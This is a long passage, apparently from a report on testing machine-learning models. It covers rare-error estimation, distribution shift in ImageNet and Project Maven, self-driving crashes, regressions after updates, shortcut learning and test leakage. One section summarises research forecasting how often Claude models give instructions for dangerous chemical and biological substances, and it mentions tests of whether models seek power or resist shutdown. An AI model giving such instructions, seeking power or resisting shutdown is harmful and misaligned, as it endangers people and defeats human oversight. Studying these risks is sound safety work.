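Liu and Feng's remedy, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains simulated cars to provoke accidents and uses only the dangerous moments for training. They report that it greatly reduces the variation and call it a significant step towards a solution. But someone still has to define which moments are dangerous, which Liu and Feng admit is hard and differs from task to task. A definition based on the distance between cars would be of little use for finding errors in recognizing launchers.

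### How many kinds of case are still missing?

Testers can estimate how often they will meet a new kind of case, even though they do not know what it will be. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. It uses the result, mentioned earlier, that kinds seen only once indicate how much is missing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ N₁/n

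where n is the number of cases in the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once.

Suppose a drone photographs 200 vehicles on a road and an analyst sorts them by type. Nine types appear more than once and account for 194 of the vehicles. Each of the other six is the only one of its type. The estimated chance that the next vehicle is of a new type is 6/200, or 3 percent. At that rate, about 300 of the next 10,000 vehicles would be of types not seen in the first 200.

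This works because a vehicle removed at random from the 200 can stand in for the next vehicle, provided that all of them come from the same source. Its type is missing from the remaining 199 only if it was one of the six seen once, which happens 3 percent of the time. With only six single sightings, the estimate is rough, and another 200 vehicles could easily have included three or ten.

The model may classify a new type of vehicle correctly. If none of the six types was in the training data, the model's answers on them give some idea of how it would handle other new types. But even if all six answers are right, the upper bound on its error rate for new types is 39 percent.

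The estimate also depends on how people sort the cases. An analyst who distinguishes a clean truck from a muddy one will count more categories seen only once than an analyst who doesn't. Feldman's warning that rare groups may not match human categories applies here too.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Language models allow another approach because they can answer the same question differently on each attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test question produces a given bad answer, even if none has produced it yet. They then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of questions.

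The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest probabilities. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst of about n questions, then for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Asking ten times as many questions has halved the exponent. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will fail one time in ten. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no failure at all.

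Most of the experiments used questions asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They had another model write 100,000 questions for each substance, then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence.

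The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error across the main experiments was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a standard bell curve to all the questions had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous mistake of underestimating the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

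In a more realistic experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and counted how many contained useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst question would produce such instructions more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, but these were multiple-choice, and the answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

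Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users' questions differ from the test questions, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of questions, while popular models answer billions. The method also requires someone to specify the bad answer in advance. It can estimate how often a known type of failure will occur, but a tester who had never thought of the bus problem with prime numbers would not have discovered it this way.

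It also does not transfer directly to the launcher detector, whose answers do not vary in this way, so its probability of error on any one image is either 0 or 1. Engineers could use the detector's confidence scores instead, but they would first have to check that those scores reflect the real risk of error.

### Small error rates over many decisions

Even a low error rate matters when a system makes many decisions. If each decision has an error probability p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is

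1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 95 percent accuracy and 30 images per item, the inspection system described earlier has a 78.5 percent chance of making at least one error on an item. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that users should expect a wrong overall result every time they use the system. That is an overstatement, because although items average 1.5 errors, about one in five would have none.

The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all the errors fell on the same few items, for example because those items had a glossy surface that the model handled badly, only 5 percent of items would have any errors. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible, every item would have at least one. Accuracy per image is the same in these two cases as when errors are independent, so engineers have to test whole items to find out which of the three is closest to the truth.

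If errors are independent, the model would need to be right on 99.83 percent of images to lower the chance of an error per item to 5 percent. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1,750 test images without a mistake.

### False alarms when targets are rare

Scarce targets cause a related problem, as the launcher example showed at the start. The share of alarms that are correct is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

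where s is the fraction of launchers that the model detects, f is the fraction of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, and b is the fraction of all vehicles that are launchers. The invented detector has s = 0.98 and f = 0.02. For 10,000 vehicles, this gives:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (as in the test) | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
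| 500 | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 200 | 0.5% |

With ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles, an analyst would have to check about 21 alarms to find one launcher. For half of the alarms to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 of the other vehicles, a twentieth of its current rate. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 3,000 images of other vehicles without a false alarm. Showing that its false-alarm rate is low enough for nine in ten alarms to be correct would take about 27,500 such images, more than five times as many as the test set contains.

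The engineers could raise the confidence score the detector needs to flag a vehicle, but it would then miss more launchers. The army could also use other intelligence to send the drones only where launchers are likely. If one vehicle in 20 in those areas is a launcher, 72 percent of the alarms will be correct without any change to the detector, as long as it performs as well there as it did in the test.

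## How far does performance fall when conditions differ from the test?

The estimate that 72 percent of the hypothetical launcher detector's alarms would be correct assumed that the detector works as well over new ground as it did in the test. Models usually do worse in new conditions. When researchers made a new version of a standard image test, using images from the same source as the original, the classifiers they tried lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. US military models used over new terrain reportedly fell to 30 percent accuracy or less. Other researchers can repeat the civilian experiments, but most military figures come from interviews and deserve less weight.

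### A new test made by the old recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied one of the mildest changes possible, a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images built by following the original procedure. They took photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site that ImageNet's makers had used, and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the intended object. They used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, because some objects, such as cars and mobile phones, had changed a lot since then. They also made a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

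Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the results included these:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

To look for the cause, the researchers split the change in the error rate into three parts:

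R̂(new) − R̂(old) = [R̂(new) − R(new)] + [R(new) − R(old)] + [R(old) − R̂(old)]

As before, R̂ is the error on a test set and R is the expected error on the source of its images. The first bracket is the effect of chance in drawing the new images. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sources. The third is how much the old score overstated performance, mainly because developers had tuned their models on the same test images for years.

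The drop is too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is at most one percentage point either way at 95 percent confidence and two points at 99.99 percent.

Tuning is a more serious suspect, since developers had competed on ImageNet for almost a decade. If it were the cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they had gained the most from earlier teams' experience with the test. In fact they lost the least. A straight line fits the results well:

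new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were simply a little harder. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the images they collected.

In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues re-examined the new test and traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the team had used crowd workers' votes to match the difficulty of the two sets. They estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This makes the models look less fragile, but it also means that a careful team trying to copy a test accidentally made a noticeably harder one.

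An army could easily make the opposite mistake of setting a test that is too easy. Suppose the analysts who label the invented launcher images discard the one in five they disagree about. If the detector is right on 98 percent of the images they keep and 70 percent of those they discard, its test score is 98 percent, but its accuracy on all the images is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4 percent. The lower figure is more relevant because a drone has to classify the difficult images too.

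### Larger changes

ObjectNet, which D'Amour and colleagues used as a stress test, is a bigger change. For this dataset, released in 2019, Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, turned to odd angles and put in unusual places. In D'Amour's experiment, ResNet-50 scored 50 points lower on these photographs than on ordinary ImageNet images, and BiT, the larger pretrained network, scored 34 points lower.

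Those photographs were staged, but WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, covers changes that developers meet in practice, such as wildlife cameras in new places, satellite images from later years and tissue slides from a new hospital. A standard model for recognizing tumours correctly classified about 93 percent of images from the hospitals in its training data and about 70 percent from the new hospital.

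### Does the test score predict performance elsewhere?

The drop that Recht and colleagues found was large, but the models' ranking changed little. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the fourth best came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. The old test was therefore still a good way to choose a model.

In 2021, Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in many other settings, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS. Across models of different designs and sizes, accuracy under the new conditions was strongly correlated with accuracy on the usual test. The correlation was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for the tissue slides.

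This helps in choosing between models, but it does not show how well the chosen model will do in the new conditions. To draw the line, researchers need labelled images from those conditions. They can't reuse a line from another task, because the slope was 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.69 on CIFAR-10. The pattern appears across models whose scores differ widely, but it was little or no help in ranking D'Amour's copies of a single network, whose scores were nearly equal. It would probably be as little help to an army choosing between two detectors that score 97.9 and 98.1 percent.

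Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in real data, the models with the best test scores can even do worst under other conditions. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they compared. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that if a change of conditions breaks a shortcut, models that rely on it should do better on the usual test and worse on the new one. On many popular benchmarks, scores on the two tests instead rise together, which suggests that those benchmarks do not test for shortcuts at all.

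Shaya's radar experiment, described earlier, produced a reversal of this kind. In familiar scenes, networks trained on whole images did better than networks trained on the vehicle alone, but in new scenes they did worse. A buyer who compared them only on familiar scenes would have picked a network that did worse in new ones.

The two sets of findings are consistent if test scores predict performance well when new conditions make every case somewhat harder, but poorly when those conditions break a shortcut the model relied on. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut cannot tell which situation to expect.

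### Can developers forecast the drop?

Developers can estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions from unlabelled images taken there. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) cites several methods for doing this. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", or outside the conditions of training.) But an army preparing for a war in a new region may have few images from there, labelled or not. Monin asks whether developers can predict a fall in accuracy using only measurements made during training.

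In the experiment, a small network learns to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each training image has a coloured pixel in one corner that reveals the answer. In many training runs, accuracy on images with and without the pixel rises together for a while. Then the network starts to depend on the pixel, and a lasting gap opens between the two accuracies.

Monin recorded nine quantities at each training step, such as the loss, the network's average confidence and the size of the changes to its parameters. A simple statistical model used the last 100 steps to predict whether a gap of more than five points would open within the next 200. It was right 74 percent of the time on a balanced set of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 71 to 72 percent of the time on two fresh batches of training runs. In runs where no gap appeared, it gave false warnings about 3 percent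 of the time, compared with at least 75 percent for a version that used only the current values.

Monin's predictor of failures under new conditions was still somewhat useful on a network of a different design, but its accuracy fell to 58 percent. A version that used only measures of the network's confidence lost less of its usefulness.

The result shows that signs of a coming failure can appear during training, but this is still far from forecasting failures in a military detector. The task had one planted shortcut, Monin excluded runs in which the gap opened too early to study, and the predictor estimates whether a gap will open soon, not how large it will become.

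### A missile detector at a new angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, publicly described a sharp fall in the performance of an experimental target recognition program. According to the news article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

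He was more worried about the program's confidence, saying, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The article's headline presents the 90 percent as the success rate the program expected. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls it a "confidence interval", but that term means a range around an estimate, which makes little sense here.

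Simpson's sentence has two plausible meanings, and under both, the program's confidence gave an operator no warning of its errors. Its average stated confidence may have been 90 percent, in which case a well-calibrated model would have been right nine times in ten, but the program was right on only 25 percent of cases. Or it may have been highly confident on 90 percent of the cases, in which case it would have been confidently wrong on at least 65 percent.

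This evidence is an officer's recollection rather than a test report. Neither article gives the number of images, the type of model or the score under the original conditions, and they differ on whether the missiles were surface-to-surface or surface-to-air. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change lowered the score. But a score this low is believable, because Shaya's radar networks did about as badly when the viewing angle changed.

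### Project Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and every US combatant command now uses software developed from it. The best-known figures on how a military model performs in the field come from this program, but they are hard to compare.

The earliest figures for Project Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, states that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

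A model can classify 80 percent of objects correctly even when most of its detections are wrong. Suppose a video shows 1,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the vehicles and 80 percent of the other objects. It will correctly flag 80 vehicles and wrongly flag 180 other objects, so about 69 percent of its detections will be wrong.

A model's score also depends on whether the tester counts frames or objects. Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first models judged each frame of video separately, so labels flickered on and off. A model that detects a truck in half of the frames has found the truck, but it scores only 50 percent if the tester counts frames.

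The most widely repeated comparison with people comes from Bloomberg, whose figures York (2024) reports in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. The article gives no rate of false alarms and no figure for soldiers in snow, where they may also do worse. The human figure also needs some caution, since Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to measure accuracy partly because it lacked a human baseline.

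In the same interview, she said that once the models had become good enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, she said, the models could not recognize tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike.

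The scores in Ukraine recovered after the team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models. Manson says in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the contractors retrained them overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts may be right, since one round of retraining can take a night and a useful model can take many rounds. The invasion began in late February 2022, and according to Kraus, US forces were regularly passing Maven's findings to Ukraine by May, after they had solved some early technical problems.

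More recent work on ships has gone better. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting models could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says the models still have many problems and that their accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

These reports are consistent but not fully independent. The interviews and the book all give Manson's account, and she works for Bloomberg, which published the comparison with soldiers. She reported on the subject for years and interviewed hundreds of people, so her account deserves to be taken seriously. But no test report is public, and several of the figures may come from the same few officials. The reports are good evidence that accuracy fell steeply when the terrain changed, but the exact size of the drop remains uncertain.

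### Can a less accurate model still find more?

People who have used Maven reasonably object to comparing it with soldiers, because the model and the analyst do different jobs. A model can search far more images than people have time for, and people can then check what it finds.

The amount of imagery makes this a strong argument. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

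Suppose an area contains 100 tanks, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images. If they recognize 84 percent of the tanks in those images, they will find about eight. A model that searches all the images and recognizes 60 percent of the tanks will find 60, and even one that recognizes only 30 percent will find 30. To match the 60 percent model, the analysts would have to examine 71 percent of the images (0.60/0.84).

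The result changes if the model produces more false alarms than the analysts can check, which is a real risk because the targets are so small. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that an object of interest fills about 0.02% of a satellite picture, so a picture has room for about 5,000 patches of that size. A model that wrongly flagged one patch in 1,000 would produce about five false alarms per picture.

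Some field evidence favours the model. During a live US raid in Somalia, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human analysts had noticed. Kraus reports that in Ukraine, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass on 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These figures reflect the combined work of people and Maven. Kraus does not report how many of the 267 were real targets, or how many the Corps would have found without Maven. Maven was probably useful, given the volume, but the figures do not measure its accuracy.

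Official statements about Maven have mostly been about speed. Whitworth told a 2025 conference that one unit's targeting work had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). He told The Cipher Brief that the system's delay had improved by 80 percent in a year. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven without giving a figure. A faster system gives people more time to check its findings, but if they don't do so, they get its mistakes sooner.

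### How battlefield data differ from test data

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) explains why autonomous military systems may not perform in use as they did in testing. These systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to develop them. Such data are hard to get in conflict, because the surroundings are harsh, changeable and complex, and because an opponent is trying to make the system fail.

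Maven ran into most of these problems. At sea, a splash of water on the lens sometimes made a model lose track of a ship, and a small drone boat with a single camera had no second view to use instead. In Ukraine, the fighting created new kinds of object, such as tanks without turrets. The model had to classify them although few or none had existed when its developers collected their images.

Data on enemy equipment are also scarce. A driverless car company can go out and film more pedestrians, but nobody can easily photograph another country's missiles from every angle and in every season. According to the article on the Air Force experiment, armed forces may also have many images of one type, such as overhead views, but very few of another that had not been useful on the battlefield. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, which can supply missing angles but can only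 show what their makers already know about the equipment.

Opponents make the problem worse because, unlike the weather, they respond to a model's weaknesses. An opponent who learns that a model misses certain cases has a reason to produce more of them. Even with ordinary concealment, the most important vehicles to find are often the hardest to see. A test on vehicles that nobody tried to hide will therefore tend to overstate a model's accuracy in war.

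The title *Known Unknowns* refers to failures that planners know will happen but cannot describe in advance. In a statement UNIDIR released with the report, Holland Michel called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* similarly concludes that anyone who designs such machines has to accept errors without knowing what they will be.

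The largest failures described here were foreseeable. Anyone who knew that Maven's early images came mostly from deserts could have predicted trouble in a snowy country, and testing the model on a few hundred labelled pictures of vehicles in snow would have revealed it. Individual errors, such as which tank the model will miss in the snow, are harder to foresee.

### What self-driving cars can show

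Armed forces rarely publish their systems' failures. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, therefore turns to cars, which also rely on learned models to recognize objects and whose operators must report crashes to the US road safety regulator. Cummings is an engineering professor and a former Navy fighter pilot. She sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

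| Type of crash | Share | Anticipated by designers? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes hard for no visible reason and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by somebody else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole or a gate | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

By her account, designers had anticipated only the two smallest groups. The other two, which made up 83 percent of the crashes, became apparent only after companies put the cars on public roads.

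A crash in San Francisco shows how a model can fail on an unusual sequence of events even when it can handle each event separately. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her. She fell underneath, where none of its sensors could detect her. The car had registered a collision just after its camera detected her, but it then drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings argues that a human driver probably would not have moved the car.

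The figure for the largest group, false detections, is less certain than the table suggests. Cummings infers it from the share of crashes that were rear-end collisions, which was half, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. But some rear-end collisions would happen even if the cars never braked for imaginary obstacles. If 30 percent of the crashes not caused by false detections were also rear-end collisions, false detections would account for about 29 percent of all crashes, not 50. Some of the sudden braking may also have had a real but minor cause that the crash report does not mention. False detections would still be a large problem that designers had not planned for.

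Shares of crashes also don't show how often the cars crash. The insurers' study mentioned earlier found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Cummings rejects claims that AI drives better than people, because human operators still help the cars remotely. That is a fair reason not to give the model all the credit, but the lower crash rate still holds for the whole system, including its remote operators. A system can be safer than the one it replaces and still fail in ways that nobody expected.

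The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a self-driving car's task is harder in some ways and easier in others. A car has to deal with everyone it meets on a public road, while a commander can restrict a weapon to an empty stretch of sea. But other drivers are not trying to deceive the car, and its makers can collect data from millions of miles of driving in the city where it will operate and correct the model after each crash. A military model may first face real conditions in the opening days of a war, which is when Maven's scores in Ukraine were lowest.

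## Why does correcting the errors found in testing not remove the rest?

When a test exposes a fault in conventional software, a programmer can find the lines responsible, change them and rerun the test. The change may cause a new fault, but most of the program stays the same, and the programmer can check which other parts use the altered lines. In the invented launcher detector, no line of code causes the model to mistake a bus for a launcher. To correct that error, engineers add training examples or change the training procedure, then retrain the model. Retraining adjusts parameters that affect every answer, so it can also make correct answers wrong.

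Military testers of AI therefore have to return to earlier phases of testing, according to both the National Academies study for the Air Force and *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024).

Even if engineers fixed every fault found in testing without side effects, most rare errors would remain. If a model has 1,000 faults that each cause an error once in a million cases, its total error rate is 1 in 1,000. A test of 10,000 cases will then reveal about ten errors, nearly all from different faults. Fixing those ten faults leaves 990 and lowers the error rate by only 1 percent. If the same error rate came from ten faults that each cause an error once in 10,000 cases, the test would reveal about six of them, and fixing those would cut the error rate by more than 60 percent. A model that has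 already been through several rounds of testing is probably closer to the first case, because the earlier rounds will have exposed the common faults.

### Answers that an update makes wrong

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured the side effects of retraining on ImageNet. They call a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. The overall error rate reveals only the balance between these cases and the ones that the update corrects:

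new error rate − old error rate = share newly wrong − share newly right

The table gives their results for four kinds of update, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Update | Old error | New error | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
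| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% | 3.7% |

The top row reflects the variation between training runs described earlier. The larger network is clearly better, but on ImageNet's 50,000 test images it makes about 2,400 mistakes that the smaller one does not. The bottom row covers only images from the original 500 classes. Accuracy on them fell because the new model had more classes to confuse them with. An army that adds new vehicle types to its detector could see accuracy on the old types fall for the same reason.

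Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when they continued training the old model instead of starting from scratch.

One remedy adds a penalty during training when the new model's outputs move away from the old model's, with six times the weight on examples that the old model got right. For the larger network, this cut the share of images that only the new model got wrong from 4.9 to 2.9 percent, but raised the overall error rate from 25.9 to 26.3 percent. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced these new errors further without raising the overall error rate, but it requires 16 times as much computing for each image, which a drone's processor may not be able to provide.

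### Updates to language models

Comparing versions of a language model is harder because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the old version gets a question right once and the new version gets it wrong once, the question may still be equally hard for both. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a newer version as reliably worse on a question only if its share of right answers was at least 20 percentage points lower than the older version's and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely explanation. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. It found no changes in at least 95 percent of the shuffles.

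| Update and subject | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
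| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update, including the four that raised the average, made the model reliably worse at some questions. The percentages would probably be lower on easier material, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent. The mathematics set has only 100 questions, so 6 percent means six questions.

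The 3.9-point fall in the last row also depends on how strictly one scores the answers. It shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but software that needs an exact format would fail more often.

Other recent comparisons had similar results. According to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 at judging search results but misjudged 5.7 percent of the results that version 3.1 had judged correctly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays, and all five changed how severely the model graded. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search product whose developers had refined its instructions until GPT-4-32k passed all their tests. With the same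 instructions, GPT-4.1 passed 98 percent and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3 percent.

It is difficult to predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates of small models with public parameters. In one question, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class and a fee of $15 per student. The old model correctly calculated that the teacher earns $7,425 a week. The new one answered $2,925, which is the total if the five weekday classes take place only once a week.

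Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty only partly predicted which correct answers an update would make wrong, and was a weaker predictor on harder tasks. The new model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No measure worked best for every update.

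An army that holds a model's parameters can avoid unwanted updates by continuing to use the version it tested. If it uses a commercial model over the vendor's network, the vendor can withdraw that version, and the army then has to test the replacement or do without.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Retraining may have more predictable side effects when a model relies on several shortcuts. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a collection of pictures for training models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95 percent of city cars have a city background, and 95 percent appear beside a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with rural backgrounds and rural objects, such as cows, equally often. Only one training picture in 400 has both an unusual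 background and an unusual object.

An ordinary network was right on 97.6 percent of pictures with the usual mix of backgrounds and objects. Its accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11 points lower when only the object was unusual, and 69 points lower when both were.

The researchers then applied methods that correct for a known shortcut, for instance by giving more weight to pictures in which it fails. One method that corrected only for the background cut the loss from an unusual background from 15 points to 4, but the loss from an unusual object rose from 11 points to 27. In the worst case, correcting for the object raised the loss from an unusual background to 60 points. This is probably because the other shortcut still predicts the label in 95 percent of pictures, so a network that can no longer use the first gains more from relying on the other.

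The same could happen to the launcher detector. Suppose the engineers discover that it relies on concrete and add pictures of launchers on grass. If most launchers in the new pictures have a support truck beside them, the retrained model may report a launcher wherever it finds such a truck. A test with launchers on different kinds of ground would show a large improvement.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that occurs naturally in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate the two. None of the carton pictures in the usual test set has the watermark, so the test could not reveal the association. When the researchers put a watermark on every test picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76 to 49 percent.

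Training a network to avoid other shortcuts sometimes made it rely more on the watermark. After training on images with altered textures, meant to reduce reliance on texture, adding a watermark raised the network's accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the difference amounts to three pictures, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

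### Tuning against the same test

Engineers usually want to know whether retraining has improved a model's score. If they keep checking on the same test set, their choices come to depend on the particular images in it. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a theory of how this affects the scores. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n cases, the largest error in the scores grows roughly in proportion to √(ln k / n). If the developer uses each score to design the next model, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n), which is far larger when k is large.

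As an extreme example, suppose a developer writes 1,000 programs that each answer the 10,000 launcher test images by tossing a coin. The best of them will score about 51.6 percent by luck. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50 percent and takes the majority vote of all 1,000 on each image. The majority vote will score about 60 percent on the test, but only 50 percent on new images.

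Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to reuse a test set more times before its scores become unreliable. A program holds the test data and compares the model's score on it with the score on the training data. If the two are close, the program reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with a little random noise added. The developer learns whether the model has overfitted but little about individual test cases.

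Tuning has done little damage on image benchmarks. As described earlier, Recht and colleagues found that the newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on a new version of ImageNet, even though developers had been tuning on the old one for years. One plausible reason is that developers use the scores to choose among sensible designs rather than to work out the answers. If an army compared 100 versions of the detector that were all truly right 98 percent of the time, the best would score about 98.35 percent, even if their errors were unrelated. That 0.35-point gain is still enough to mislead an army that chooses between versions on a difference of 0.2 points.

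### Test questions in the training data

Leakage, in which test cases get into the training data, can distort test results much more than tuning can. A model trained on the test cases can memorize the answers, whereas tuning gives developers only the scores.

SWE-bench Verified is a recent example. It contains 500 programming problems, each taken from a real fault in public software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, usually tests that rejected correct repairs. Such tests are the programming equivalent of the wrong labels discussed earlier.

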